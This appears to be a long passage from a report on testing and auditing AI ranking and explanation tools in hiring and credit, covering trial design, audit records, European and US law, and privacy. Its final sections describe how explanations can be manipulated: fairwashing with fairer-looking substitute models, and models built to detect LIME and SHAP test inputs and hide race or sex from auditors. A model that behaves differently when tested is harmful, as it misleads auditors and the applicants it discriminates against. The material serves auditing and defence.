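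The eighth infant was the real test because the clinicians thought the risk was low, but the system put it at 76%. One clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but wanted to watch the child more closely. The system had prompted a second look, which would be valuable if the clinicians had missed something but would otherwise cause needless worry. The study does not report whether they had missed anything, and nine infants are too few to show whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

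### Whether an explanation could help at all

Some of these disappointing results may have been predictable. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose working out the most an explanation could improve decisions before testing it on people. Their method starts from an ideal decision maker who knows exactly how every feature relates to the outcome and always draws the right conclusion.

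An explanation of a score adds nothing for this ideal decision maker. Software computes it from the features and the score, so it cannot contain more information about the applicant than they do. Real people can still benefit, because they overlook features or misjudge their importance. A manager may learn something from an explanation about the right answer that she had not worked out, or it may help her use information she already has.

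The test has three stages. Suppose managers have to pick the better of two applicants, each equally likely to be better.

1. Compare the ideal decision maker with and without the applications. Without them, even the ideal decision maker is right only 50% of the time. If the applications would raise that to 80%, there are 30 points to gain. If they would raise it only to 52%, no explanation of them is likely to help much.
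2. Subtract what people already achieve. If managers reach 70% by themselves, an explanation can add at most ten points. If they reach 79%, it can add one.
3. Give the explanation to some managers at random and not to others, and measure the difference. A gain of two points is disappointing if ten were available, and would be impossible if only one was.

The ceiling is higher if managers know something the applications leave out. Researchers can test this by checking whether managers' own choices improve on the best prediction from the applications. A new source of information can also raise the ceiling. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from AI interviews may be especially useful in hiring for early-career technical jobs, where résumés contain relatively little information. Such a report adds information about the applicant, while an explanation of a résumé score only reworks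 what is already in the résumé.

Guo and colleagues applied their test to two earlier experiments. In one, people were not very good at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised their accuracy by ten percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little that readers had not already used, and their effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one.

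The fake-review experiment also had a group that saw words highlighted at random. Their accuracy rose by seven points, compared with ten for people who saw the real highlights. Most of the benefit of highlighting may therefore have come from something other than the reasons, perhaps from making people read more carefully. If the experiment had compared the real highlights only with no highlights, researchers would have attributed the whole gain to the reasons.

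### A trial for a ranking tool

An employer that wants to know whether explanations help its managers could start with the first two stages of this test, which require only a group of managers who choose between applicants without AI. If those managers already do about as well as the applications allow, the employer can skip the remaining stages.

Otherwise, it needs a set of pairs with a known right answer. Past hiring records are a poor source, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The employer could instead take real applications and alter one in each pair so that it meets the job's stated criteria less well. Experienced recruiters who have not seen the tool's ranking should then confirm which applicant is better.

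*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes tests that combine such pairs with pairs of equally qualified applicants, where the right response is no preference. Including these ties is useful because rankings often hide them. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) compared ordinary rankings with a method that gives each candidate a set of possible ranks. The two methods generally showed low agreement on whom to put forward, which suggests that the choice can be arbitrary.

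Each manager might judge 24 pairs of applicants. The tool would rank the better applicant higher in 15 pairs and lower in five, and the applicants would be equally good in the other four. The five errors should resemble the tool's real ones. For example, the higher-ranked applicant's experience might be in the wrong industry, or somebody might have typed a mark incorrectly. Managers should not know how many errors to expect, but the error rate should be close to the tool's real rate. Otherwise the trial would have the same weakness as the house-price experiment.

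*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) argues that an explanation's score means little unless it is compared with alternatives, including no explanation. The employer could randomly assign each manager to one of six groups and let every group read the full applications.

| Group | What managers also see |
|---|---|
| Applications only | Nothing |
| Ranking only | Which applicant the tool ranks higher |
| One-sided | The ranking and reasons for the higher applicant |
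| Two-sided | The ranking and reasons for both applicants |
| Random differences | The ranking and true differences that a program picked at random |
| Unranked | Reasons for both applicants, in alphabetical order |

Comparing the two-sided group with the ranking-only group shows whether the explanation helps. Comparing the two-sided group with the random-differences group shows whether the reasons matter, or whether any list of facts would make managers read more carefully. The unranked group tests whether hiding the order reduces over-reliance, as hiding the recommendation did for house prices. Before showing any reasons, the employer should check that they reflect how the tool produced its ranking and that the applications support them.

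*Beyond Proxy Metrics* also considers using AI models as stand-ins for human participants. Such a simulation might help an employer drop an explanation that performs much worse than the others, but it is a poor substitute for managers in the final trial. In the research the paper cites, simulated participants generally reproduced the main effects of experiments but not the exact averages or the spread of responses.

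The main measure should be how often managers choose the better applicant. Managers should also estimate the probability that each choice is right, so that the employer can calculate a Brier score. For ties, the employer should count how often managers express no preference. It should report results separately for pairs where the tool was right and pairs where it was wrong, so that another employer can estimate the effect with a tool that makes more or fewer mistakes. The employer can measure understanding by asking managers to predict how the tool would order a few new pairs. Questions about trust and satisfaction should come last, so that they do not influence the choices.

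Buçinca and colleagues found that people could learn from contrastive explanations even when seeing the explanations did not make their decisions more accurate at the time. The trial could therefore end with several pairs that managers judge without the tool. Managers who have learned which details matter should judge these pairs better than managers who have only followed the tool's advice.

Such a trial needs many more people than most of the 2026 studies had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in over-reliance from 60% to 50%, an employer needs about 390 decisions per group on pairs where the tool is wrong. If each manager judges five such pairs, that means at least 78 managers per group, and probably more, because decisions by the same manager tend to be similar. An employer that cannot recruit that many should drop some of the groups rather than shrink them all. Comparing the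 ranking-only, two-sided and random-differences groups would still show whether the reasons themselves help.

If the explanation passes, a field trial can show whether it still helps in ordinary work, where managers are busier and nobody knows the right answer. One possible measure is feedback from candidates, who at Jobindex can say whether a job suits them when a recruiter contacts them. However, Jobindex also trained its recommendation algorithm on this feedback, so good feedback might partly reflect that recruiters followed the algorithm. A better measure would be one not used to build the ranking, such as ratings of the applicants by interviewers who have not seen the tool's scores.

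## Keeping a record from which a decision can be re-examined

A trial can show whether explanations help managers in general, but an applicant who is not offered an interview wants to know whether that decision was sound. An auditor who reviews it months later may find only the explanation that the manager read. The auditor cannot tell from that text alone whether the system ranked the applicants for the reasons given.

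The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from such a case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian court that heard her case saw clear indications that this was untrue, because the company's information suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company's explanation alone was not enough to work out why the operator had refused her.

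An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what the company should give the woman it had scored: her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. This is roughly what someone would need to redo the calculation. An audit record should likewise let an auditor rerun a ranking, regenerate the reasons, and compare both with what the manager saw.

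Rerunning also lets the auditor ask questions that nobody asked at the time. A list of 200 applicants contains 19,900 pairs, and the manager may have read explanations for three of them. If the employer stored only those three explanations, the auditor can examine only the comparisons the manager chose.

### What to keep

| What to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every applicant's data, as the model received them | Find errors that arose between the application and the model |
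| The whole ranked list, with unrounded scores | Check the ranks, the cutoff and how close the decision was |
| The model version, its weights and the steps that prepare the data | Calculate the scores again |
| The explanation program and its settings | Generate the reasons again, and explain other pairs |
| The comparisons that the system offered and those that the manager opened | See what she could have looked at and what she did look at |
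| The exact text and charts on her screen | Compare them with the regenerated reasons |
| Her decision and her reasons, with the time she wrote them | Judge her reasoning separately from the model's |

Some of these are easy to keep in a useless form. In the student ranking, the marks are put on a common scale using their averages and spreads. An auditor who has the weights but not those averages and spreads cannot apply the weights to a mark of 65.5. Rounding can also make the record useless. To two decimal places, the first four students all score 1.00, so their order looks arbitrary.

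The employer should keep the explanation's settings because changing them can change the text even if the model stays the same. If the program samples mixed records, the employer should also keep the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. With the same seed and software, the auditor should get the same sample.

A reason the manager wrote before anybody complained is better evidence than one she wrote afterwards, so the time she wrote it matters. The employer could alter the file later. An easy way to detect this is to calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody changes a single character of the file, and send it to an outside party on the day of the decision. The auditor can later recalculate the hash from the file and check that it matches the one sent. The outside party never sees the applicants' data.

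### Recording how the manager responded

The record should show more than whether the manager accepted or overruled the ranking, because she can accept a ranking while rejecting the reasons for it. Castelnovo and colleagues distinguish four responses, according to whether the user agrees with the reasons and whether she is satisfied with the ranking. They use this distinction to argue that their explanations leave people in control. An employer could also record which of the four responses the manager gave, and attach a follow-up to each.

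| | Keeps the order | Changes the order |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the reasons | No follow-up, apart from random spot checks | Record what she knew that the model did not, and check whether it applies to other applicants |
| Disagrees with the reasons | Send her objection to whoever maintains the model, and record her own reasons for keeping the order | Do the same, and look again at other applicants near the cutoff whom the disputed reason affected |

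If many managers agree with the reasons but change the order because of the same missing fact, the employer should consider adding that fact to the model.

An ordinary log does not record when someone disagrees with the reasons for a ranking but accepts the order. Suppose a manager thinks it absurd to count tenth-grade marks but would have preferred the same candidate anyway. The shortlist looks the same as it would if she had approved of every reason. The system still counts the marks when the next manager compares two candidates, and this time they change the result.

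An answer of "disagrees" needs a follow-up question, because it could mean at least three things. The fact may be wrong, for example because somebody mistyped a mark, in which case the employer should correct it and rerun the list. The fact may also be right but irrelevant to the job, or relevant but given too much weight. These last two are objections to the model, and the manager could be mistaken about them. Castelnovo and colleagues recommend that users discuss such changes with each other, since a surprising reason is sometimes a discovery.

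The grid also works only if the manager read the reasons. A manager who never opened them has neither agreed nor disagreed, so the log needs a separate entry for "not opened", which the software can record automatically. The form should require about the same effort for every response. If changing the order means writing a paragraph while keeping it takes one click, busy managers will keep it, and the log will overstate how much they agree with the system.

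### A filled-in record

Here is how the record might look for the fifth and sixth students in the recruitment example. The marks and scores are real, and the rest is invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Five interview places, 14 September 2026 |
| Data for 00079 | Final school marks 90.9, tenth grade 84, degree 64.5, science, no work experience |
| Data for 00188 | Final school marks 65.5, tenth grade 78.5, degree 67, science, work experience |
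| Scores and ranks | 00079: 0.99418, fifth. 00188: 0.98720, sixth. Full list attached |
| Model | Logistic regression, version 1.2, with weights and scaling values attached |
| Explanation settings | Log-odds contributions, all differences shown, largest first for each candidate |
| Comparison offered | Last candidate above the cutoff against first below it, by a rule fixed on 1 September |
| Comparisons opened | 00079 against 00188, at 10.42. No others |
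| Text shown | Full wording attached |
| Response | Agrees with the reasons, changes the order |
| Decision and time | Interview 00188 instead of 00079, at 10.55 |
| Manager's reason | "The job involves customers from the first day. 00188 has a year of shop work and 00079 has no work experience." |
| Source of the reason | Second page of 00188's application |

Suppose 00079 complains. The auditor could go through the record as follows.

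1. She calculates the hash and compares it with the one that the outside party received. If they differ, somebody has changed the file, and she needs to find out what changed before relying on it.

2. She compares the data with the original applications. A mistake in 00188's marks would matter less here than usual, because the manager chose 00188 for work experience. A mistake in the entry on 00079's work experience would undermine the decision.

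3. She runs version 1.2 on the full list. The scores should match to the last digit kept. If they don't, she either has a different model or different data, and any reasons she generates will explain a ranking that the manager never saw.

4. She generates the explanation again and compares it with the stored text. In this case, final school marks should come first for 00079 and work experience first for 00188. If the stored text had left out work experience, the manager would have made her decision in spite of a one-sided explanation.

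5. She applies the manager's reason to everybody else. The first four candidates all have work experience, and so does 00188, so the new shortlist consists of the five highest-ranked candidates who have any. The manager was consistent to that extent. But she gave *customer* experience as her reason, and the seventh and eighth candidates, 00140 and 00070, have also worked. The log shows that she opened no comparison with either. The auditor reads their applications to see whether one of them had more relevant experience than 00188.

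6. She asks whether the reason was a proper one for this job. If the advertisement mentioned work with customers, it probably was. If it did not, 00079 had no chance to describe any unpaid experience of that kind.

The first four steps establish the system's part in the decision. The last two assess whether the decision was justified, and the model is of no use for them. The auditor might reasonably conclude that the ranking and the explanation were sound, that the manager had a good reason for preferring 00188 to 00079, and that she should have checked two more applications before acting on that reason.

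### When the ranking came from a language model

Step 3 usually fails with a language model, which can give different verdicts on the same texts because it normally picks each word partly at random. Setting it to pick the most likely word every time reduces the variation, but verdicts may still vary if the model runs on a supplier's servers, because small rounding differences can depend on what else the servers are processing.

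The remedy is to treat the verdict as a frequency. Suppose the foundation that had to choose between two reading projects runs its judge 20 times, ten in each order, and proposal A wins 18 times. A year later, the auditor runs it 20 times with the same prompt and settings. If A wins 17 times, she has reproduced the result as closely as chance allows. If A wins nine times, something has probably changed, because chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 tries. The supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, for example.

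If the foundation ran the judge only once, the auditor has less evidence. She might rerun the judge 20 times and find that A now wins 12. That wouldn't show that the original verdict was wrong, but she could conclude that the judge has no stable preference between the proposals and that the foundation should have let a person decide.

The record of each run should contain the complete prompt (including any standing instructions), the exact texts in the order the judge received them, the model's full version name, the settings, and the whole output rather than a tidied summary. If a second model shortened the rationale before anyone read it, the record should include both versions.

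Once the supplier withdraws the model, no record makes a rerun possible unless the foundation used a model whose weights it could download and keep. Running the prompt on a successor shows what a different judge would choose, but it isn't evidence of why the first one chose A. The foundation should therefore run any tests that need the model while it is still available. For an important decision, that means swapping the order and editing the features that the judge cited, then storing the edited texts and the results. An auditor who can't repeat those tests can still check that the edits were fair and that the stored verdicts support the stated reason.

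If even that is missing, she should record that the ranking cannot be reproduced and have someone judge the two proposals afresh. This can settle whether the decision was justified, but how it was made will remain unknown.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules in Europe or the United States gives people the right to know why a specific person ranked above them.

| Rule | What it requires | Comparison with other people |
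|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | An explanation of how an automated decision used the person's data | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Automatic logs, which the user of the system keeps for at least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and overrule the system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
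| US Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Not in the notice, though lenders may use one to find the reasons |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A yearly bias audit and advance notice to candidates | Between groups only |

In CK's case, the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. Because the explanation must cover what was "actually" applied, the right comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one it had reported to CK, it had to explain the difference.

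The court added that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her own data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation that doesn't involve anyone else.

This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing, which seems to exclude a manager who reads a ranked list and chooses for herself, but the boundary is unclear. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier judgment, SCHUFA, in which the court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. A log of the four responses might become evidence on this point. If it showed that managers kept the system's order in nearly every case and rarely opened the reasons, an applicant could argue that the employer was drawing strongly on the score.

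The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions in which a person takes part. Its right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The introductory recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers more narrowly to decisions based mainly on the output. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so somebody in CK's position would rely on the GDPR.

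The duty to keep logs requires much less than the record described above. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for which a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. An employer could meet this requirement without storing the text that a manager saw. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such systems must keep the logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and inform individuals who are subject to decisions made with its help. *Article 26* limits the duty to keep logs to those under the organisation's control, so an employer that rents a ranking service should make sure that its contract gives it access to them.

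Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. An explanation with reasons on both sides could help with all three, but the article doesn't prescribe any form of explanation.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the list includes employment and credit assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, contains no change to the wording of Articles 12, 14 or 26.

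The Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a system that is on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that buys a ranking tool in 2027 and never substantially changes it might therefore never have to keep these logs.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems do not start until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

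American law on credit is older and more specific. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant is entitled to the principal reasons for the refusal, and failing to reach the qualifying score is not an acceptable reason. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used. For scoring systems, the official commentary suggests identifying the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

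The first method produces an item-contrastive explanation that compares the applicant with a typical profile from just above the cutoff. But the applicant never sees the comparison. The notice may list only "length of employment", without the average or even the fact that the applicant's employment was too short. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the related notices for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

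New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares the selection rates of groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The law does not give rejected candidates a right to the reasons for their own results.

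### Explaining a rank without exposing somebody else

A manager already has both applications, so comparing them for her discloses nothing new about either applicant. The conflict arises when the organisation gives an explanation to someone outside it. If the employer tells 00079 that 00188 got the interview because of a year of shop work, it reveals part of 00188's employment history. Leaving out the name may not help, because the two students attended the same university and 00079 may recognise the description.

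Some reasons can be rephrased so that they don't mention another candidate. For example, "The job requires experience with customers, and your application did not mention any" gives candidate 00079 the manager's reason. This works when one candidate failed to meet a requirement, but less well when both candidates had the quality and one had more of it.

If the manager had kept the original order and candidate 00188 had asked why she didn't get an interview, the explanation could have compared her with a typical profile instead of another person.

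| | 00188 | 00079 (5th) | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final school marks | 65.5 | 90.9 | 73.3 |
| Tenth-grade marks | 78.5 | 84 | 81.2 |
| Degree marks | 67 | 64.5 | 72.4 |
| Work experience | Yes | No | 4 out of 5 |

Comparing 00188 with the average instead of with 00079 hides 00079's marks but changes the explanation. Her degree marks count in her favour when she is compared with 00079 but against her when she is compared with the average, and her work experience no longer distinguishes her from most of the shortlist. Two of the five also had lower final school marks than she did, which she could not guess from an average of 73.3.

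An average of five people is also not very private. If 00188 knows four of their final school marks, she can calculate the fifth from the average to within a fraction of a point. A larger group protects people better but has to include candidates further from the cutoff, which makes the profile a worse guide to why she missed it.

Giving the cutoff score reveals less. The employer can tell 00188 her score, the score she needed, and which changes to her record would have reached it. On the illustrative weights, for example, a final school mark above 81.1 would have been enough. Such an explanation could satisfy the GDPR, judging by the CJEU's remark about changes in a person's own data. The exact cutoff is the last successful candidate's score, so a rounded figure is safer. If applicants can ask about as many changes as they like, they can work out the weights, which the employer may regard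 as a trade secret.

With either method, 00188 can't check whether the employer's average is right or whether the fifth candidate reached the stated score. CK's case raised the same difficulty, because the expert thought CK needed other people's scores to verify her own. The court held that a company that considers information protected, whether as other people's data or as a trade secret, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally refused access wherever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this case-by-case weighing.

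Disclosure to the authority alone protects the comparison person best and gives the most reliable check, if the authority has the staff to carry it out. The GDPR already allows authorities to obtain all the data they need and binds their staff to secrecy. But the authority needs the full list, the model and the settings, because with only the employer's explanation it is no better placed than CK was.

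An employer can prepare for this by keeping the record in two layers. The first is the full record, which holds every applicant's data under code numbers, with the names in a separate file that few people can open. The second is a version for the applicant, which gives her own data, the cutoff and the reasons without identifying anyone else. The employer should generate both from the same run so the authority can check that the applicant's version is accurate.

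Keeping the full layer forever would create a privacy problem, since most of the people in it never complain. The employer should set a deletion date that allows for the time applicants have to bring a claim, which may be longer than six months, and should suspend deletion for any list under dispute. The suspension should cover the whole list, because without 00140's data the auditor could not check whether the manager had overlooked a better candidate.

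## Auditing many decisions, and explanations that mislead the auditor

An auditor handling a single complaint can read one explanation closely, but to find out whether a ranking tool puts a group at a disadvantage, she has to tally the results of many explanations. Suppose an employer has used the same tool for 1,000 vacancies. For each one, the auditor compares the last applicant above the cutoff with the first below it and asks which features decided their order. A feature decides the order if removing its contribution would reverse the order. In an additive model, this means its contribution is larger than the score gap.

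In this invented example, an employment gap (a period without a job) decides 180 of the 1,000 pairs.

| | Pairs | Woman ranks lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap decides | 180 | 130 | 72% |
| Employment gap does not decide | 820 | 350 | 43% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 480 | 48% |

If the 180 pairs were a random selection from the 1,000, the woman would rank lower in about 86 of them, and the chance of more than 105 would be less than one in a thousand. So the penalty for employment gaps falls mostly on women, which could happen even if the model never received anyone's sex. The overall result looks balanced, with women ranking lower in 48% of all pairs, because they do better than men in pairs where the employment gap does not decide the ranking.

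The auditor cannot tell from the count how many interviews women lose because of the penalty without also knowing who ranks higher in each pair. Suppose a man ranks higher in 100 of the 130 pairs where the lower-ranked candidate is a woman, and a woman ranks higher in 20 of the 50 pairs where the lower-ranked candidate is a man. Flipping all 180 pairs would then give women 100 places and take away 20, a net gain of 80. With other combinations, the net change could range from a gain of 130 places to a loss of 50.

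Several features can decide the same pair, so the counts for different features may add up to more than 1,000. A feature can also matter without deciding any pair. If three features each contribute 0.2 to a lead of 0.6, removing any one of them leaves the order unchanged. Applicants on either side of a cutoff tend to have similar scores, so small contributions decide more of these pairs than of pairs drawn from the whole list.

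Flipping a pair also doesn't prove that the lower-ranked person would have got the interview, since somebody else might overtake both applicants. The auditor should neutralise the employment gap for everyone and rerun each full list. If the employer is thinking of dropping the feature, she should also retrain the model without it, because the new model may penalise the same people through a related feature, such as total years of work.

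### Whether the penalty is deserved

The pairs show whom the penalty affects but not whether employment gaps predict anything about the job. The auditor also needs outcome data, which show what share of female applicants and what share of male applicants the employer interviewed and hired. Finally, the auditor needs validity data, which show whether people the tool ranks higher do better work.

Comparing the performance of current employees with and without past employment gaps can mislead an auditor about whether a penalty for gaps is valid, because applicants with gaps had to be stronger in other ways to be hired despite it. The penalty may have been about right if they now perform only as well as their colleagues, and was probably too heavy if they perform better.

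For future vacancies, the employer could run a better test by interviewing both applicants whenever the employment gap decides who gets the last place, using interviewers who have not seen the ranking. In each of these pairs, all the other features together favour the lower-ranked person. If the rest of the model is sound and employment gaps predict nothing, that person should do better in more than half of the pairs. In 180 pairs, chance alone would usually produce between 77 and 103 wins for the lower-ranked applicants, so 110 wins would be good evidence that the penalty is too large. Interview ratings are still only a stand-in for job performance, and the interviewers may dislike employment gaps too.

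The auditor should look at women and men separately here, because a year of parental leave and a year of failing to find work may look identical in the data but predict different things. She should also check how much accuracy the model loses without the feature. If the loss is negligible, the employer has little reason to keep a penalty that falls mainly on women.

### Similar applicants with distant ranks

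An auditor can also compare applicants instead of reasons, looking for pairs who are almost the same in everything relevant to the job but whom the tool ranks far apart. This check applies the principle of individual fairness, which requires consistent decisions for similar people.

Suppose two applicants have the same degree and the same amount of experience, and scored 71 and 72 on a test, but one ranks 12th and the other 140th. The explanation should name a difference large enough to account for the gap in rank. If it lists only the one-point difference in test scores, it has left something out. The cause might be a typing error, a threshold at 72, or a feature the employer did not disclose, such as postcode.

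Rank alone can exaggerate the problem, because a hundred applicants in the middle of a long list may have nearly equal scores. The auditor should therefore compare scores as well. She also has to decide what counts as similar. If she requires similar employment histories, she won't find the penalty for employment gaps, which many pairs would otherwise show. The check also misses unfairness towards people who have no close match. If every applicant from one district attended the same school, the auditor may find nobody from elsewhere to compare them with.

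### When managers change the order

Auditors can use the employer's log of managers' responses for a third check, to look for unfair decisions that examining the model would not reveal, since managers can decide unfairly even when the ranking is fair. Suppose managers reversed the order of 100 of the 1,000 pairs, moving up 30 women and 70 men. Women had ranked lower in 480 pairs and men in 520, so among candidates who had just missed the cutoff, managers moved up about 6% of the women and 13% of the men.

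The difference has at least two possible causes. Managers may forgive men for things they hold against women, or the tool may underrate some men for a reason that managers can see. The auditor can tell these apart by comparing cases in which the same feature decided the order. If managers overlook employment gaps in men's applications but not in women's, the managers are probably at fault. If they make the same correction for both sexes and more men need it, the error is probably in the model.

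### An employer can choose its explanation

All these checks assume that the contributions are correct, but an employer that calculates them has an interest in the result. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the system to work well, as when developers look for a fault in their own model. In an adversarial setting, the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests, as when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may sue.

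In an adversarial setting, an explanation can mislead without being false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours a certain demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. Instead, it tells her that she would have got it with twice the income. Both explanations can be true of the same model, but only the first would help her in court.

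There are usually many such statements to choose from. For each person in a well-known set of German credit records with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. The bank can also choose how to calculate contributions, since reasonable methods often disagree and each has its own settings. It can choose among models too. On a set of diabetes records, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the researchers show a patient for whom the SHAP method gave different reasons for the two models' identical prediction.

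Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of opaque models, produced after the decision, are unsuitable for holding a reluctant organisation to account. Their argument is weaker for an additive model with known weights, where the contributions to a score gap can be calculated directly. Even then, the employer can choose the comparison item and which reasons to show. Bordt and colleagues also observe that an organisation has more reason to be truthful when it expects to keep dealing with the same people, because they may stop trusting it if it gives a false explanation. An auditor who returns every year therefore has more influence than a rejected applicant, who usually asks once, provided that the auditor can test the explanations.

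### A fairer model as the explanation

An employer can go further and explain its model with a different one. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed how easily a company could do this. Fairwashing means giving people the false impression that a model is fair. The researchers imagined a company whose decisions draw complaints from a group of people. Their program searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce most of the opaque model's decisions about the group but treat men and women, or two racial groups, more equally than the model does. The company can then present one of these lists as an explanation of its model.

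Unfairness here means the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. On census data, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, its unfairness between men and women was 0.13. The best substitute agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had an unfairness of 0.058. A separate auditing program ranked sex as the model's second most important feature and as the substitute's least important. On data about reoffending, the substitute agreed with the model less often, on 74.8% of people, and its unfairness between racial groups was 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17.

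Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. For each of 2,634 women who received an unfavourable prediction from the census model, the program could find a rule list that gave the same prediction and was perfectly fair among people similar to her.

An auditor who can run the real model can expose the substitute model used to explain decisions for a whole group. The two models give the same answer for about nine people in ten, so the substitute can look fairer only because of the remaining tenth. The auditor needs the real model's decisions to list the people on whom the two disagree. She can then count the women among them who get a favourable prediction only from the substitute.

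In the original study, substitutes matched the model slightly less well on people outside the group they were built for, which might have offered another way to detect them. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues showed in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such substitutes can also rationalise later decisions about other people, and that they carry over to other opaque models. The researchers expect detection to be difficult in practice. As a safeguard, they propose calculating how much unfairness varies among all the simple models that closely match the opaque one. If it varies widely, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model itself is fair.

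### A model that behaves differently when tested

An auditor who calculates the contributions herself can still be misled, because an employer can build a model that detects the calculation. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of a real record, many of which look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building models that based their decisions only on race or sex when a record looked real, and on a harmless feature when it looked altered.

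The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced race or sex as the most important feature in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the openly discriminatory model.

| Data | Hidden criterion | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
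| 1,994 American communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to mislead LIME hid the criterion while making exactly the same decisions as the openly discriminatory ones. Misleading SHAP was harder. It changed up to a quarter of the decisions, and when the researchers used two harmless features instead of one, it succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor has reason to use more than one method and not to announce them in advance.

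These models were extreme, and a simple count would have exposed them. The version that completely fooled LIME gave every Black defendant one prediction and everyone else the other. A real employer would more likely hide a moderate preference, which would be harder to see in the explanations or the counts. Researchers have since looked for explanation methods that resist this kind of manipulation, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt.

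Comparing two applicants directly does not solve the problem, because the calculation still creates mixtures of their records. Near-identical pairs of real applicants are safer, since a model cannot treat them as tests without also changing its treatment of real people. If the auditor has to write her own records, they should be complete, plausible applications submitted through the same channel as real ones.

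### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor might be able to catch false explanations by collecting enough of them. For example, if the explanation for Chloe's rejection is that the tool rejects people like her for weak references, but the tool accepts many similar people with equally weak references, the explanation conflicts with the tool's decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out when this method can succeed. Their auditor receives a random sample of people, with the system's decision about each person and an explanation of that decision. She cannot choose the people or look inside the model.

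In this framework, an explanation is a simple rule that should hold for everyone within some region around the person whose decision it explains. Its error is the share of people in that region for whom the rule gives a different result from the system. The auditor chooses how much error to tolerate, then tries to estimate how many explanations exceed that limit. To do this, she needs to see several people in the same region. The smaller the regions, the more people she needs in total.

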